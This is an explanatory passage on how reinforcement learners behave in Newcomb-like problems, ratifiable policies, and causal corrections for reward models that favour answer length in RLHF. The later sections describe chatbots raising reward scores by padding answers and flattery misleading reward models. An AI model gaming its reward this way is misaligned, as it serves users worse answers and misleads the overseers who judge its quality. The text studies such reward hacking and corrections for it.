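In Newcomb's problem, whether the learner's averages are causal or evidential values depends on what the predictor knows. Suppose the learner experiments by choosing with a coin toss, and the predictor can foresee how each toss will land. The factors that determine the toss then influence both the choice and the contents of the box. The learner doesn't observe those factors, so Schulte and Poupart's condition fails and the averages are evidential values.

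In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) note that one can estimate evidential values by watching similar agents face the same problem. They add that to estimate causal values by experiment, someone outside the problem must assign the acts at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen.

A predictor may instead know only the learner's policy, meaning the rule that gives the probability of each act. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, use a small version of Newcomb's problem with this kind of predictor. The transparent box contains 5. The opaque box contains 10 with the same probability that the learner's policy gives to taking one box, and is otherwise empty. The average rewards are:

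| Probability of taking one box | After taking one box | After taking both | Whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, but a policy of always taking one box earns twice as much as always taking both.

A learner whose policy changes over time can get either answer from its own history, depending on whether it compares average earnings within each period or over all rounds. Suppose it takes one box in 90% of its first 100 rounds and in 10% of its next 100. In the early rounds, taking one box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 14. In the later rounds, the averages are 1 and 6. But over all 200 rounds, taking one box averages 8.2 and taking both averages 6.8, because most of the one-box choices come from the early rounds, when the opaque box was usually full.

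This is Simpson's paradox again, with the policy as the common cause of the act and the contents of the box. A learner who follows the law of effect over the whole history will favour taking one box, but one who compares only rounds played under the same policy will favour taking both. Schulte and Poupart's result implies the latter because the policy influenced each choice.

The learner could also assign values to whole policies and compare the figures in the last column. It would then take one box every time. A causalist who could commit herself before the predictor acts would choose the same policy.

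Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, find a similar ambiguity when an agent makes a series of choices. An evidential agent can treat either its next act alone or its whole future policy as evidence about hidden facts. Evidential decision theory therefore has two natural extensions to a series of choices, while causal decision theory has only one.

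### Where a learner can settle

Many reinforcement learning programs estimate the reward that follows each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act the policy might select has the highest expected reward given that the learner follows that policy. The proof assumes that the estimates become accurate for any policy the learner settles on, and that the learner eventually almost always takes the act with the highest estimate.

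Suppose the learner settled on a policy under which some other act was better. Its estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would switch to the better act, so it wouldn't have settled.

In the small Newcomb problem, always taking both boxes is ratifiable, because taking one would earn 0 instead of 5, but always taking one box isn't, because taking both would earn 15 instead of 10. A learner that meets the theorem's conditions can therefore settle only on always taking both, which earns 5. A learner that stops experimenting early may stay with one box and keep earning 10, because it never finds out that taking both would earn more. For such learners, Bell and colleagues prove only that all the acts a settled policy still selects must be equally good.

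A problem can also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose the learner plays against a copy that follows the same policy. They each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing A is ratifiable, but so is always choosing B, because switching to A while the copy keeps choosing B would earn nothing. Choosing A with probability 1/3 is ratifiable too. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the best policy.

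Bell and colleagues think self-driving cars may face similar problems. Suppose a company chooses at random each day whether a car drives carefully or aggressively, and other drivers don't know which. Careful driving may turn out better because it leads to fewer accidents. But if every car of that type always drives carefully, other drivers may learn that they can cut in front of it, which lengthens its journeys and removes some of the safety benefit. The experiment correctly measures the effect of driving carefully on one day, but not the effect of adopting careful driving as a known policy.

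### Learners that never settle

Every problem of this kind has a ratifiable policy if the rewards change smoothly as the policy changes, but a learner may never reach it. Bell and colleagues use a version of Death in Damascus in which Death knows the traveller's policy. She gets a reward of 10 if she avoids him and 0 if she doesn't, with no penalty for travel. The only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time, which gives an average reward of 5.

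One common kind of learner takes the act that looks best almost every time and tries the others occasionally. It always strongly favours one act, so it can't settle on an even mixture. Death is therefore nearly always waiting in the city the learner favours, and the learner's average reward is close to 0. Another common kind, the softmax learner, gives every act some probability, with more for acts with higher estimates. It can approach a mixture if it becomes more selective slowly enough.

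Bell and colleagues tested softmax on a version of Death in Damascus where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. Going to Aleppo two thirds of the time is then the only ratifiable policy and also the best one. In simulations of 5,000 rounds, the learner found this policy reliably when it became more selective slowly, but less often when it did so quickly.

Slowness isn't always enough to make a learner settle. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each act a third of the time. Whenever a softmax learner gets close to this policy, its experience tends to push it away again, and they prove that it will almost surely never settle.

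Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors with a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, against an opponent who plays each move as often as the learner does. Learners that nearly always chose the move that looked best kept switching between moves, and each cycle lasted longer than the one before. Even the overall share of rounds in which they played "rock" didn't seem to settle. Bell and colleagues believe it never would, but haven't proved it.

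These results concern simple learners that assign values to acts and don't cover programs that adjust their policies directly. Bell and colleagues suggest that a program could learn to predict reward from the whole policy instead, which would in principle avoid the problem. They leave open how practical this is.

### Rewards that depend on a sign

So far, the learner has received the correct reward for each outcome. Oesterheld (2019) instead studies overseers who reward an act according to its expected utility, and shows that the learner's behaviour can then depend on the overseer's decision theory as well as its own. For example, if the overseer gave the advice program a reward of −37 for recommending the herb and −18 for advising against it, the program would learn to advise against the herb, however carefully it experimented.

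A program trained to predict rewards or other outcomes may rely on a feature that accompanies a good outcome without causing it. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) describes an early example of a related mistake, in a program that learned a model of how a simple game works rather than a model of its rewards. In the game, a character needs food to stay healthy and collects keys to open chests. In two of the three layouts, the character usually picked up a key before eating. Its view of the food was also unreliable, so holding a key helped to predict when its health would improve, and the program wrongly learned that keys improved health.

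Random moves rarely corrected this mistake because they didn't randomize whether the character held a key when it reached the food. The layout still put the key in its path first. The researchers therefore rewarded the character for finding situations that the model predicted badly. The character learned to use up the key on a chest and then eat, which showed that food improved health without a key.

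The program found the correct model more often with this method than with random play or play for the game's ordinary rewards. Rewarding the character for the model's errors also worked better than having it test particular links chosen in advance. But the researchers had selected the features by hand, and the game was very simple. When they added more features, two of their three methods stopped finding useful tests.

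### Reward models that favour length

A similar problem arises in training chatbots. Nobody can write an exact formula for a good answer, so developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which one people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If careful writers tend to write longer answers, length is a sign of quality in the comparisons, and the reward model may give higher scores for length itself. The chatbot can then raise its score by adding words.

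*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this with a hidden factor, user engagement, that makes answers both better and longer. The reward model's inputs are the length and an imperfect measure of the content. It gives length a positive weight, although length has no effect on people's preferences in the simulation.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that quality equals engagement, that length equals engagement plus random variation, and that the content measure equals quality plus random error. If engagement and the two random parts are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the best prediction is

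Predicted quality = 1/3 × content measure + 1/3 × length

Adding three units of padding raises the predicted quality by 1 but doesn't change the real quality. However, a program that ignores length predicts the quality of existing answers less well, with an average squared error of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Length is therefore useful for choosing among existing answers, but rewarding it is harmful when someone is writing a new one.

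The correction in the simulation first removes the parts of the content measure and the preferences that length can predict. Length then gets a weight close to zero, which is correct there. In reality, some questions need long answers, so a weight of zero may be too low.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a correction on actual language models. During training, a penalty discourages the reward model from relying on length. Chatbots trained with either version of the corrected reward model performed better than one trained with a standard reward model that subtracted points for length. The researchers also had the reward models rank 50 answers to each prompt to see how closely rank still followed length. These comparisons support correcting the reward model itself, but the benefit depends on the strength of the penalty, which developers have to choose.

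Subtracting points in proportion to length assumes that every extra word inflates the score by the same amount. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains a small additional model to learn how the inflation varies with length. The researchers used the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers and to label preferred and rejected answers for training a chatbot. Results improved on several benchmarks, and the preferred answers were longer than the rejected ones by a smaller margin than with other methods.

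A smaller difference in length doesn't by itself show that the correction worked. One method in *CoLD* (2025) estimates the effect of length from the average score of answers of similar length, then subtracts it. Suppose that 200-word answers deserve 5 points out of 10 on average and 400-word answers deserve 7, because careful people write more. A 400-word answer that deserves 8 then gets a corrected score of 1, while a 200-word answer that deserves 7 gets 2. The correction puts the worse answer first because it removes real differences in quality along with the bias.

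Some methods try to avoid this. *CoLD* describes one that splits the score into length and quality parts, then combines them differently depending on the question. *CoLD*'s own correction is for models that score each step of a mathematical solution, where a longer step may look more convincing without being more accurate.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to separate the features of an answer that affect its quality from those that merely accompany it. On mathematical problems, its reward model's scores depended much less on answer length than the scores of strong competing models did. Adding flattering phrases to the training data as a misleading sign of quality lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points on questions similar to the training data and 1.1 points on other questions. It was still more accurate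 than the competing models on both.

These are small losses, but the researchers already knew that length and flattery could mislead a reward model. A model that passes both tests may still rely on a feature that nobody has thought to check. Shapley values might reveal such a feature, though they wouldn't show whether it makes answers better. Developers could find that out by changing the feature, keeping the rest of the answer the same, and asking people which version they prefer.
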